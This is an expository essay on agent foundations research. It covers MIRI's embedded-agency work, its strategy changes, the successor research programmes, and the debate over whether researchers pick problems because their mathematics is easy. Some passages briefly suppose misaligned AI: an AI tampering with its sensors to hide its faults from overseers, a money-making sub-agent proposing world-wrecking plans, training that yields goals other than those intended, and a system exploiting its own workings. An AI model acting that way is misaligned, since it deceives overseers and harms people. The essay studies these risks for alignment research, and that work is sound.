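# Judgments on the change of direction in agent foundations research

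## What the original research was and what followed it

Agent foundations is the search for a general mathematical and conceptual account of agents. Its purpose is to help solve AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them. An agent is anything that forms beliefs about the world and chooses actions to bring about certain outcomes. People are agents, and so, in a limited way, is a program that trades shares. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have good theories of agents. Researchers in agent foundations hold that these theories fail in an important way, because they describe an agent that stands outside the world it acts on, while every real machine is part of that world.

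The field began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. Most researchers in the field now work elsewhere and use other mathematics, such as learning theory and the geometry of neural network training. They and their critics disagree about whether that change was an advance.

MIRI called its original programme highly reliable agent design. In the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein asked how to design a system that reasons well and behaves as intended even in situations its programmers did not foresee. Much of the work was in logic. MIRI's researchers studied how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted, how an agent should compare actions when it can predict its own choice, and how a system can reason about itself without paradox.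 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, also of MIRI, later regrouped these questions under the name embedded agency, which covers the problems that arise because an agent is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world.

### A world that contains its own forecaster

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, draw the contrast with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, and he interacts with it only by seeing the screen and pressing buttons. His mind can hold the whole game and every other game he might be playing, so he can work out where each sequence of presses would lead and choose the best. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, and no fixed set of buttons separates her from it.

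The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised an exact theory of Alexei in the form of an idealised agent called AIXI. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing its observations. It halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length, so simpler worlds count for more. It then drops the programs that its observations contradict and takes the action with the highest expected reward across the rest. No computer could run AIXI, but this matters little to Demski and Garrabrant, who want to understand rational agency and don't plan to run it. They object that AIXI succeeds by being far bigger than its world, which Emmy cannot do even approximately.

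Suppose Emmy wants to predict tomorrow. A complete model of her world would have to include everything in her head, including the model itself, as well as everything outside it, so it would not fit in her head. She might do better to store only the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe, which could be short enough to fit. Tomorrow's events would follow from these as theorems follow from the axioms of arithmetic, but she would not have time to derive them. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help much because it assumes that a reasoner already knows all the consequences of her beliefs. MIRI calls uncertainty about such consequences logical uncertainty.

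Even with unlimited time and memory, Emmy would still be in difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road that is still under construction, where the crew will read the map and build the road to prove it wrong. If the map shows the road passing north of a hill, the crew will take it south, and if the mapmaker redraws the map, the crew will change its plan. Learning more about the crew does not help, because the map itself affects where the road goes. Emmy's forecasts have the same problem whenever something in the world responds to them, and Emmy herself responds to them because she uses them to decide what to do.

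Game theorists can solve the simplest cases. When two players of rock-paper-scissors can read each other, any definite prediction of their moves fails once both know it, but the forecast that each will play each move a third of the time stays true. However, the theorist supplies this forecast from outside. Players who must work it out by simulating each other never finish, because Alice has to simulate Bob, who is simulating Alice. In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a hypothetical device, the reflective oracle, that answers questions about machines which themselves consult the device, and answers at random where a definite reply would contradict itself. Agents that use it can hold consistent beliefs about a world full of agents like themselves, but they also need unlimited computing power, so the result doesn't help an agent of Emmy's size.

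Demski and Garrabrant sort the difficulties under four headings, and forecasting of this kind falls under embedded world-models. Under decision theory, they discuss an agent that must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten. If it can prove that it will take the five, it can also prove that taking the ten would earn it nothing, since any statement follows from a false premise. Given long enough to search for proofs, one simple version of this agent always takes the five. The other two headings are robust delegation, the problem of building a successor smarter than oneself and being able to trust it, and subsystem alignment, the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from working against it.

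### Deconfusion

Soares gave an early justification in *MIRI's Approach* (2015) for this research, including the work on reflective oracles, which nobody at MIRI expected engineers to install. MIRI looked for problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". Soares's example is a machine whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible, running on a computer the size of Jupiter. Nobody could write the program, even though computing power is no longer a constraint and the goal does not involve human values.

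Answering questions from an indestructible box that scores each reply is an easier task than making diamonds. An agent could do it by brute force, treating every program as a hypothesis about the box, as AIXI does, and giving whatever answers the hypotheses not yet ruled out predict will score highest. It would never need to examine the contents of a hypothesis, whereas a diamond-maker must find the carbon atoms in its model of the future and count the bonds between them. The diamond-maker must also be able to find those atoms again after it discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons.

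Soares cared about such an artificial problem partly because of the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how to program a computer to play it perfectly, given enough computing power, and it took another 46 years to get to Deep Blue, which beat the world champion. Someone who knew only what Poe knew was not ready to write a practical chess program. Soares thought that AI researchers were in about the same position as Poe, at least as far as diamonds were concerned. MIRI took up only those problems raised by its question that mathematicians could make progress on right away, that ordinary AI research was likely to neglect, and that nobody could safely leave for an AI system to solve.

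MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) uses the term "deconfusion" for the aim of such work, which is to make a muddled concept clear enough to reason about before anyone tries to build with it. Soares describes it there as reaching the point where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". A ten-year-old who wonders what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation is confused, and so were the best mathematicians of 1700. Students today can avoid that confusion without being any cleverer, because Georg Cantor and others worked out concepts that can be taught. Soares suspected that "optimization", and the idea of "aiming" an AI system at a task, were still as poorly understood as infinity was in 1700.

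Yudkowsky made the same case as fiction in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue set in a world that has aircraft but not calculus or Newtonian mechanics. Beth, of the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not arrive there. She is trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth for ever. Alfonso, a sceptic, objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but replies that anyone able to land a rocket on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so she is alarmed that nobody can solve it. Alfonso is also unimpressed by her institute's work on adding up many tiny vectors, which is the beginnings of calculus.

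Beth's "tiling positions" problem is a joking reference to MIRI's work on "tiling agents", a simplified setting for agents that build successors they can trust, and her "logical undiscreteness" refers to logical uncertainty. She thinks present methods have roughly zero chance of reaching the Moon, and claims only that her mathematics might raise that chance. The dialogue explains very well why someone would study toy problems, but it is weaker as an argument that MIRI had chosen well, because the reader already knows that Newton's mechanics was there to find. Nobody knows whether there is a comparable theory of agency to find, and Beth herself admits that the cannonball may turn out not to matter.

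### MIRI's changes of strategy

MIRI's focus on agent foundations began in 2013, according to its January 2024 strategy update. From 2017 to 2020 it worked mainly on what it called engineering-heavy research. Most of that work was secret, but its aims included new foundations for optimisation, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method engineers use to train neural networks. Agent foundations research continued on a smaller scale. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), MIRI announced that it was moving away from the directions begun in 2017. In January 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, left at the end of June 2024 to work independently. According to MIRI's newsletter, Soares and Yudkowsky had come to doubt that agent foundations research would yield significant results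 in time.

### The lines of research that followed

Several of the successors had started years before the team left, and MIRI had helped fund some of them. The successors are still small. Matt Dellago's page on the discussion forum LessWrong has an announcement for Agent Foundations 2026, a five-day conference with room for about 35 people.

Vanessa Kosoy leads the learning-theoretic agenda, which states alignment problems as questions about what learning agents can provably achieve. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) starts from AIXI and lists its faults. Several also appear in *Embedded Agency*, including that a realistic agent's hypotheses do not include the true world. This does limited harm to prediction. If a Bayesian reasoner gives a hypothesis a starting probability of 1 in 1,024, its total predictive accuracy will never fall more than ten bits (the base-2 logarithm of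 1,024) behind that hypothesis's, even if every hypothesis it considers is false. There is no such general guarantee for action, and Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to supply one. Its hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the course of action that does best under the least favourable distribution in the set. Such a hypothesis can be right about part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. Kosoy and Appel were the only staff of their research group, CORAL, when Kosoy, in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, sought funding for a third researcher.

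John Wentworth's line of research is natural abstractions. The hypothesis, as stated in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is that the information about a system that matters far away from it is usually much simpler than the system, and that many different kinds of mind will settle on roughly the same simple summaries. For example, the temperature of a gas summarizes the motions of countless molecules. Wentworth took over the problem of how a small agent can model a large world at several levels. This is also the diamond-maker's problem of locating diamond in its own model. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, the examples of agency include financial markets and bacteria looking for sugar. According to *The Plan − 2025 Update*, the project focused mainly on natural latents, a mathematical definition of these summaries, in 2023 and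 2024.

Singular learning theory came from outside the field. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for statistical models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. The geometry of those settings affects what a model learns and how well it generalises. Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland have led the theory's use in alignment, where researchers look for changes in that geometry as a network trains. These researchers share a concern with the earlier ones more than they share their mathematics. MIRI warned in 2018 that training might produce a system whose internal goals differ from those it was trained for, much as evolution, which selects for reproduction, produced humans who use birth control.

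Computational mechanics is a theory from physics about the least an observer must remember to predict a process as well as possible. James Crutchfield and colleagues developed it from the 1980s onward. Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, who founded the research organisation Simplex, apply it to trained networks and look for the observer's changing beliefs in the network's internal activity. Their question is close to the one about embedded world-models, but it concerns a real network instead of Emmy.

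Work on agents made of agents has no single leader. It grew out of subsystem alignment, a problem Demski and Garrabrant illustrated with an agent that wants to save the world and creates a sub-agent to make money for that purpose. The sub-agent then proposes plans that would wreck the world to make more money. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which MIRI counted among its most interesting public results of 2020, describe a situation by a set of options for the agent, a set for its environment, and the world that results from each pair. Researchers can draw the line between agent and environment in several places, and so define exactly when one agent is part of another. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has since pursued a theory in which a large agent is a coalition of smaller ones.

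Judgments on the change of direction fall into three groups. Some people see a retreat to problems whose mathematics is easy. This is the streetlight charge, named after the man who searches for his keys under the lamp because that is where he can see. Wentworth brought it against alignment research at large in *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It* (2024). Others see a necessary turn towards the systems that companies are building, a concern they share with prosaic alignment, the school that assumes advanced AI will come from roughly today's methods and works on those directly. A third group denies that the subject changed much and regards the newer work as the same inquiry into agency in new terms.

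## The charge that researchers choose problems because the mathematics is easy

Every science starts with simplified problems, so there is nothing wrong with choosing an easy one. The streetlight charge is that ease decided what researchers work on, whatever reasons they give, and that solving the easy problem will not help with the hard one. In the joke, the man's search under the lamp is absurd because he knows he lost his keys in the park. It would be sensible if he hoped to find a torch there and take it back to the park. Critics of alignment research have said a lot about why researchers drift towards easy problems. They have said much less about why solving those problems would not help with the hard ones, and the charge fails without that argument.

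### Alice, Bob and Carol

Wentworth set out the charge at length against mainstream alignment research in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024). According to Wentworth, most people in AI safety work on problems they can make headway on rather than those likely to decide whether humanity survives. Wentworth does not try to prove this, and refers readers to earlier posts for the case against particular research plans. The essay is about how the field got into this state.

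Selection explains part of why researchers work on easy problems, and it doesn't require anyone to be lazy or dishonest. Wentworth imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on alignment. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when its overseers can't check. Bob works on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob gets some small results and carries on. His funders keep supporting him because they can see he is making progress on something, and nobody can easily measure how his work affects humanity's chances. If this happens often enough, most of the field ends up working on easy problems.

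Wentworth points out that selection would have this effect even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. The model is a possible explanation of how a field could go wrong, but it is not evidence that agent foundations has.

People can choose whole theories of the problem by the same mechanism. Wentworth describes Sam, the head of an AI company, who wants to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as general as a person's. Sam also needs a safety strategy, and two prominent thinkers, Eliezer and Paul, offer him their views. Eliezer thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Paul's view, on a loose reading, might sometimes permit racing. Sam makes Paul's view official, and a version even more favorable to racing spreads through the company.

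Selection can't be the only explanation, because Wentworth also sees newcomers turn away from hard problems of their own accord. Carol, like Alice, takes up eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that an AI system able to tamper with its sensors could hide its faults, so engineers could no longer improve it by finding and fixing them. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all. Wentworth thinks this is the first time she has considered the real problem. But she sees nowhere to start and returns to something easier within seconds.

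Carol justifies her choice of problem after making it, and if someone argues her out of one reason, she soon gives another. She may add a simplifying assumption and insist that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that she only wants to make marginal progress, or that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the rest. Most often, in Wentworth's experience, she doesn't think about the matter, because the people around her act as if her work is useful.

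Wentworth admits that the charge is unfair to the researchers it describes. It is also hard to test, because someone who flinched from the harder problem and someone who carefully decided that the easier one should come first will give the same reasons. Personal impressions conflict, so they don't settle the matter either. One reader doubted that flinching was common, since researchers win respect for pointing out new difficulties. This reader judged that about 90% of the alignment researchers in their circle were doing work that looked good for the main problem. Another had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over two years and thought that the vast majority were doing what was tractable and comfortable.

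Wentworth made a better argument in the discussion that followed. Researchers usually tell Wentworth that their work may be a useful part of a larger solution to alignment, and rarely that it will solve alignment. But the part has to fit, and nobody knows yet what the rest of the solution looks like. Researchers must therefore make the part general enough to remain useful when much else has changed, and Wentworth thinks that most have not tried. Because this claim is about the research rather than anyone's motives, a critic could check it one project at a time.

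### Physicists and the ILIAD exemption

Wentworth proposes recruiting people who can see how to approach the hard problems, since they will have no reason to avoid them. In Wentworth's experience, physicists often can, and the level needed is roughly that of a physics postdoc. Formal qualifications matter less, and Wentworth has only an undergraduate degree. Most recruits in recent years came through university clubs of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find ways to do the most good. These clubs attract fairly typical science and engineering students. Wentworth has tried training people, but found no substitute for years of technical study. Wentworth also thinks the physicists should have a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that it rewards progress on the hard problems.

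Such a community already exists on a small scale at ILIAD, a theory conference. Wentworth thought most people there seemed unlikely to flinch, because they saw ways to approach the hard problems, and many were making progress. Wentworth adds that people who aren't theorists sometimes make progress too, and said in the later discussion that researchers in singular learning theory were heading in a useful direction. Anyone who quotes the essay to criticize the newer mathematical work is therefore using it against people Wentworth meant to praise.

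But the exemption is a problem for the selection model. The ILIAD theorists stayed in the field because they were making progress, and so did Bob. A theorem is at least as visible to a funder as a small experiment. Wentworth can tell the two cases apart only if he already knows which problems are the hard ones, and the model was supposed to explain why people get that wrong. If selection for visible progress is as strong as Wentworth believes, theorists should worry about it too.

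### The same charge against theorists

Wentworth relied partly on a review by Soares (2022), *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, to argue that particular plans lead nowhere. Soares asked whether each of about a dozen approaches, if it succeeded, would help with a difficulty Soares calls the sharp left turn. The difficulty is that an AI system's abilities may at some point start to carry over to a great many new tasks, and Soares expects that whatever made it behave well until then will not carry over in the same way.

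This test is fairer than the story about Carol because it doesn't depend on motives. One of the plans was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares objects that nobody knows how to keep a system aimed at any chosen goal through the sharp left turn, even the goal of making diamonds, and that truth is much harder to specify than diamond. The plan would work only if someone had already solved the hard problem. Soares counts at least nine approaches whose proponents either assume the problem away or hope to avoid it.

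Soares judges theoretical research more favorably by comparison. Soares credits work on natural abstractions with attacking the actual problem, but doubts the hypothesis behind it. Soares covers Kosoy and Garrabrant in three short paragraphs and some footnotes, after warning that this discussion would be especially cursory. Soares thinks they have identified poorly understood aspects of cognition, and that understanding these better would help somewhat in working out how to aim a mind at a goal. But at the previous decade's pace, Soares would expect such research to need a century to provide enough understanding to align an AI system. Early breakthroughs might shorten that, or fifty people might succeed where three to six would not.

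Soares is complaining here about speed and numbers, and clears Kosoy and Garrabrant of streetlighting without examining their mathematics. He does not discuss infra-Bayesianism or Cartesian frames, or explain how either would help an AI system keep its goal through the sharp left turn. His verdict is also not independent, since he notes that MIRI funded, or offered to fund, almost every researcher whose work seemed likely to help if it succeeded.

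Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who took part in the meetings of MIRI's agent foundations team, brings this charge against theorists. Benson-Tilsen thinks nearly all alignment research after about 2004, including the team's own, was streetlighting. Benson-Tilsen was arguing this in team meetings by 2019 at the latest, but the others either disagreed or didn't understand.

Benson-Tilsen describes how theorists often answer when asked what the mathematics they are doing today has to do with preventing AI from killing everyone. They say, in essence, that some large topic, such as logical uncertainty or negotiation, must be relevant somehow, and that they have a formal version of one small aspect of it, which is interesting in its own right. They plan to work on that for a month or a year, then step back and ask what it has taught them about the topic as a whole.

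Benson-Tilsen accepts that mathematics and science usually advance when people follow interesting and tractable questions. These people tend to reach the central problems in time, because those problems turn up everywhere. Benson-Tilsen thinks that even the alignment field of 2024 would eventually solve the real problems if it kept going, even if all its computers disappeared, but that this would take a very long time. Benson-Tilsen wants researchers to approach the philosophical questions directly because alignment has a deadline and depends on aspects of mind that nobody has yet conceived of.

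This gives up the claim the charge most depends on. If the tractable problems do lead to the hard ones, the theorist who works on them is at worst slow, and the critic has to show that another method would be faster. Benson-Tilsen has written an essay about the alternative but describes its proposals as barely more than a few guesses at a method. A sceptic with experience in decision theory asked why anyone should believe that the alternative would have produced better results. Benson-Tilsen replied with a fuller criticism of the usual approach but gave no example of the alternative succeeding. Another reader asked what would be left to work with after setting aside experiments, proofs and settled philosophy.

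### What happened in learning theory

Ngo's evidence for the charge is that theory in academic machine learning went astray for decades. His example is reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. Ngo wrote in 2026 that, until recently, almost all of its theory dealt with the "tabular" case, in which the system keeps a separate entry for every situation it might meet and so learns nothing from one situation about similar ones. Theorists preferred this case because they could prove things about it, although no table could list all the situations a useful system will face.

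Ngo's other example is statistical learning theory, which for decades concentrated on models with few adjustable parameters relative to the amount of data. Neural networks often have far more, and the theory did little to explain why they predict new data well. In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman complained that everyone in machine learning wanted to be a theorist, and asked why heavily parameterised networks did not overfit (fit chance patterns in their training data and then fail on new data). Ngo says theorists could no longer ignore the question once deep learning had taken off and researchers saw, for example, that networks could memorise randomly assigned labels. Ngo is less sure why theorists had neglected it, but suspects that ease of proof was important.

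Rif A. Saurous, a graduate student in Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT from 1997 to 2002, read a draft and corrected this history from memory. The theorists there did not insist on few parameters, and their best-performing method, a kind of support vector machine, had one for every data point. They believed that a model generalises well when something limits how complicated its behaviour can be, and they had results showing that the size of a network's weights could matter more than their number. Saurous recalls that they went wrong by relying on examples with few dimensions. A curve that passes through every point on a flat graph has to swing wildly between them, but a function of many variables can confine its swings to directions where there are no data.

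Saurous then described a case that fits the streetlight charge better than Ngo's original example. Yann LeCun would visit the laboratory and show impressive results from neural networks, but whenever its members tried to reproduce them, their networks failed to train. They retreated to methods that were easy to train and had better-understood mathematics, and they took each advantage as confirmation of the other. About ten years later, faster hardware and the work of Geoffrey Hinton and others showed that they had been wrong. They were able people with a serious interest in how brains learn, but they dismissed the approach that turned out to matter, partly because they had a good theory of a different one.

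Singular learning theory and infra-Bayesianism, two theories in the newer alignment work, made the mathematics harder by dropping convenient assumptions that earlier theories relied on. Singular learning theory drops the assumption that different parameter settings behave differently, and infra-Bayesianism drops the assumption that the true world is among an agent's hypotheses. Researchers who were simply looking for easy mathematics would probably not have made these choices, though this does not make either theory useful for alignment.

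Mathematical convenience also influenced the older research. One defender of agent foundations concedes that the field has mostly studied ideal agents, mainly because they are more tractable and the mathematics of realistic agents isn't developed enough yet. The defender also gives a better reason, which is that agents that can reflect on themselves and change may converge on some stable form, and a theory of ideal agents might describe it. But MIRI's own criteria, as Soares explained them in 2015, limited it to problems on which mathematicians could make progress right away.

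In a comment on Soares's review, a theorist reported having constructed an agent that eventually at least matches human intelligence and provably will not try to kill everyone, provided that its designer sets one parameter high enough. The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, and the agent requires more computation than any computer can perform. The theorist regards these as problems for computer science and the underlying idea as sound. Demski and Garrabrant think the assumption about the true world hides much of what makes agency difficult.

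Both generations of theorists chose problems partly because they could solve them, but they simplified different things, so it would be misleading to call the change a retreat from hard problems to easy ones. MIRI's researchers often allowed their agents unlimited computing power so that they could study self-reference. Researchers who now study the geometry of training work with real networks, and can do so without first settling what it means for a network to have a goal.

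### Whether easy problems lead to hard ones

Leo Gao, a machine learning researcher, agrees that most prosaic alignment work is basically streetlighting but rejects Wentworth's conclusion that the whole field has gone astray. Gao calls that conclusion a nirvana fallacy, the mistake of dismissing real progress because it falls short of an ideal. Gao compares it to research on language and vision, where specialists used to argue that larger neural networks could not be progress towards real intelligence because the networks learned syntax without meaning or had no model of the world. This view was wrong, though it was reasonable at a time when networks often failed at quite basic reasoning, and the researchers who tried to reach general intelligence more directly did no better.

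Gao thinks at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, are useless for building AGI, but that the field still moved alarmingly fast because a few people did good work. Wentworth answered that the trouble with alignment was that the bad work also attracted the most attention and followers, not that there was so much of it. Gao replied that the same had been true of AI in general. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and hardly anyone noticed the paper that showed how predictably such models improve with size. At the time, nobody could be sure whether a program that wrote a news story about unicorns was a first step towards AGI or just an amusement.

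Gao and Wentworth partly agreed about interpretability, the attempt to work out what is going on inside a trained network. Gao offered it as an example of mainstream research that might lead to the hard problem. Wentworth agreed that it plausibly could if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have, but would not call interpretability prosaic alignment.

Gao's analogy shows that experts can be badly wrong when they dismiss work on an easier problem as irrelevant, but not how often this happens. People remember language models because they worked, and few remember the other papers from those conferences. Language researchers could also read a larger model's output and see that it was better, whereas nobody can yet test an alignment method on the superintelligent system it is meant for.

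LessWrong's users review each year's posts, and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* names a review of Wentworth's essay by "Thomas" as one of the more interesting. This is probably the review in which Thomas Kwa gave the essay minus four points. The reviewer argues that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers rightly prioritising tractable problems, and that most of the essay is someone who likes physics-style approaches complaining that the average alignment researcher has different tastes. The reviewer also says that Wentworth is wrong on points anyone can check, such as the technical background of the people in MATS, a training programme.

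The argument from tractability is stronger than it may sound, since Alice acts on it too. She abandons the most important problem she knows of because another month on it would achieve nothing, and Wentworth says she is right that she lacks traction. If Bob made a mistake, it was to choose a problem whose solution has no value. Neither his results nor his enjoyment of getting them is evidence that he did so.

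Another reviewer gave the essay plus four points and found its description of flinching insightful, but questioned an assumption behind the charge. Wentworth treats alignment as a field that exists to solve one given problem, and judges research by whether it addresses that problem directly. The reviewer would prefer a field that aimed at deep scientific understanding, in which people with well-developed taste could do great work by following their curiosity. Theorists in such a field would not have to say in advance how a theorem will help. A difficulty with this view is that the statisticians Saurous remembers also had curiosity and taste.

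Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose truthfulness plan Soares had criticised, defended indirect work on different grounds. The plan was never expected to solve the hard part of alignment, which Cotton-Barratt could not see clearly enough to attack. Since a premature attempt might well miss the point, it seemed better to work on related questions and return now and then to see whether the central one had become clearer. Cotton-Barratt likened this to the "rising sea" of the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who preferred to build general theory around a problem until it became easy to solve, and admitted that in this case that might never happen. The man in the joke who searches under the streetlight knows that he lost his keys in the park, but if researchers cannot yet state the hard problem, a critic can't easily show that they are looking in the wrong place.

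Kosoy agrees with Wentworth that the field needs a separate community, and has said what its members should do. Kosoy defines work outside the streetlight as mathematical theory together with experiments that test theorists' hypotheses or produce the data that would help them most. This excludes many experiments on current AI systems, in which researchers measure some behaviour and try to improve it without any theory in mind. MIRI's early logical work doesn't meet the standard either, because it was theory without experiments, and Kosoy has separately criticised MIRI for neglecting earlier research. The definition can't by itself answer the charge, because a theorist could design excellent experiments to test a theory of something unimportant. Kosoy describes the theory and the experiments as more or less necessary but not sufficient.

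Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, was flattered by Wentworth's praise but did not want the conference drawn into what looked like a culture war. Gietelink Oldenziel found blanket dismissals of mainstream research silly and named several parts of it that looked valuable, including sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret, and debate, the topic Wentworth gave to Bob. Gietelink Oldenziel also expects experiments in ordinary machine learning to be essential to any well-grounded theory of how networks learn. Theory may come too late or fail, and if it succeeds, it will have to engage with mundane systems.

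Gietelink Oldenziel relayed Shai's view that people who disagree with the mainstream should either show what is wrong with it or do better themselves. Otherwise they may settle into being outsiders who discuss interesting ideas without making real progress. Kosoy accepted that mainstream work has value but thought an additional researcher would now achieve more on foundations, which far fewer people study. This is again an argument about priorities, and it would hold even if no researcher had ever avoided a hard problem.

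Benson-Tilsen came closest to explaining why the newer mathematics might not lead to the hard problem, objecting that singular learning theory and interpretability, like neuroscience, describe minds at the wrong level. Someone who wanted to understand a computer's operating system could watch the electric charge in its memory chips. Everything the system does would show up there in some form, but the observer would learn far more from the code that divides processor time among programs. Similarly, every difference between two states of mind corresponds to some difference between neurons, but a description in terms of neurons leaves out what the thoughts are about.

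Defenders replied that researchers in these fields know about this problem and that many are working on it, but Benson-Tilsen did not believe this. One defender gave the example of heredity. To explain why children look something like a combination of their parents, biologists needed genes as well as a good description of noses and eyebrows. Benson-Tilsen agreed that the discovery of genes was very important, but pointed out that many questions about how organisms build their structures are still open, and thought the questions about minds were more like those. The defender also worried that an AI system that understood its own low-level workings better than people did could exploit them. Benson-Tilsen doubted that matching the system's knowledge would stop it, and preferred to understand mental states well enough to build a system that did not want to exploit its workings. The objection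 still applies to singular learning theory until someone can use the geometry of a network's parameters to explain what the network is trying to do.

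## The case that theory must apply to trained neural networks

Companies build their most capable AI systems by training neural networks, and no engineer writes down what such a network should believe or how it should decide. A theory of agents could be correct, and even address a hard problem, without helping anyone make these networks safe. This is the best argument for the change of direction. Daniel Dewey put a version of it to MIRI in 2017, before most of the newer work began.

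### Dewey's assessment and Soares's reply

Dewey led technical AI safety research at the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and the standard decision theories are unsatisfactory descriptions of how an AI system should reason, and that people should be very worried if they can't describe what an advanced system is doing. He regarded highly reliable agent design as a kind of basic science, which has often uncovered truths nobody could have predicted. He also thought MIRI had significantly advanced decision theory as a branch of philosophy.

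Dewey doubted that engineers would ever be able to use MIRI's results. MIRI hoped to describe good reasoning completely, starting from axioms that are attractive in themselves. Dewey could not find a single case in which such a description had helped anyone design a real AI system or explain, predict or fix its faults. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought this made a much weaker case than MIRI's. He reasoned that if the results were going to apply to advanced systems, some should already apply to existing ones, especially if the advanced systems turned out to be similar.

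Dewey's example was a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and learns to predict what comes next. In theory, someone could describe it as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction that AIXI uses. Dewey suspected that this description would do little to help an engineer understand how the network works or might fail, because the concepts that explain its behaviour may be quite different from those of Solomonoff induction.

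Dewey gave highly reliable agent design about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, assuming that it matured and that nobody did much other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% because he preferred an alternative, training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He argued that such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people had endorsed, though he called this argument loose. He also counted it against MIRI that few AI researchers had become advocates of its work, though he knew such evidence could mislead. He thought professional philosophers were wrong to take so little notice of MIRI's decision theory.

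Soares accepted Dewey's account of MIRI's reasoning with one main change. He said the danger lay in choices that look minor early on but later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared them to a choice the designers of the C programming language made in the early 1970s. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start, and programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later. Soares did not think an advanced system needed to be free of bugs or provably safe. He thought a careful team was more likely to fail because it couldn't get its system to work, or because it could see that the system was misaligned but didn't know how to fix it in time.

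On the lack of applications, Soares replied that AIXI had added little because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used. He offered better examples of useful theory, such as the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. Machine learning researchers use Bayesian arguments to justify their methods, and Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. His examples show that abstract theory can have practical uses, but they are weaker evidence that MIRI's theory would, since he could only predict its uses. When Dewey asked which failures the research would prevent, a defender of MIRI answered that particular problems usually had no simple link to particular failures, and that a better general understanding would help with many failures at once.

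Much of Dewey's remaining hope for the research came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite unlike the machine learning of 2017. Companies have since made great progress with neural networks, so his doubts are now harder to dismiss.

### Regret

Kosoy connects theory with neural networks by proving things about what a learner achieves, whatever goes on inside it. An agent's regret is the most reward it could have obtained minus the reward it obtained. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers every day for 1,000 days. One lever pays a dollar 60% of the time and the other pays a dollar 50% of the time. Someone who knew which was better could expect to make $600. An agent that spends 50 days on the worse lever while it finds out can expect $595, so its regret is $5, or half a cent a day. If the regret per day shrinks towards zero as the number of days grows, it is fair to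 say that the agent has learned which lever to pull.

A regret bound is a proof that regret will not exceed a certain amount. AIXI does well on average across a vast range of possible worlds, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that people observe only one world and want a guarantee that applies to it. Kosoy sees human evolution as a hint that such guarantees exist. Natural selection favoured people who could gather berries and run away from lions, and their descendants can write software and design rockets.

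In an exchange with the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, Kosoy claimed that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing regret on average across the worlds in some natural prior (a starting assignment of probabilities to possible worlds). Her claim includes deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the actions. If she is right, theorems about regret already apply to neural networks, and researchers would only have to find out which prior suits them and how fast their regret falls. Kosoy thinks there are already some leads, including a theorem about what three-layer networks can learn.

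The claim is partly true by definition, because Kosoy would not call an algorithm reasonable if it failed the test. Most of its content comes from the word "natural". Without that word, anyone could defend a program that always pulls the left lever by choosing a prior that contains only worlds where the left lever is better, since the program has no regret in those worlds. Kosoy acknowledges a similar difficulty about goals, since any behaviour is ideal for an agent whose only goal is to behave that way.

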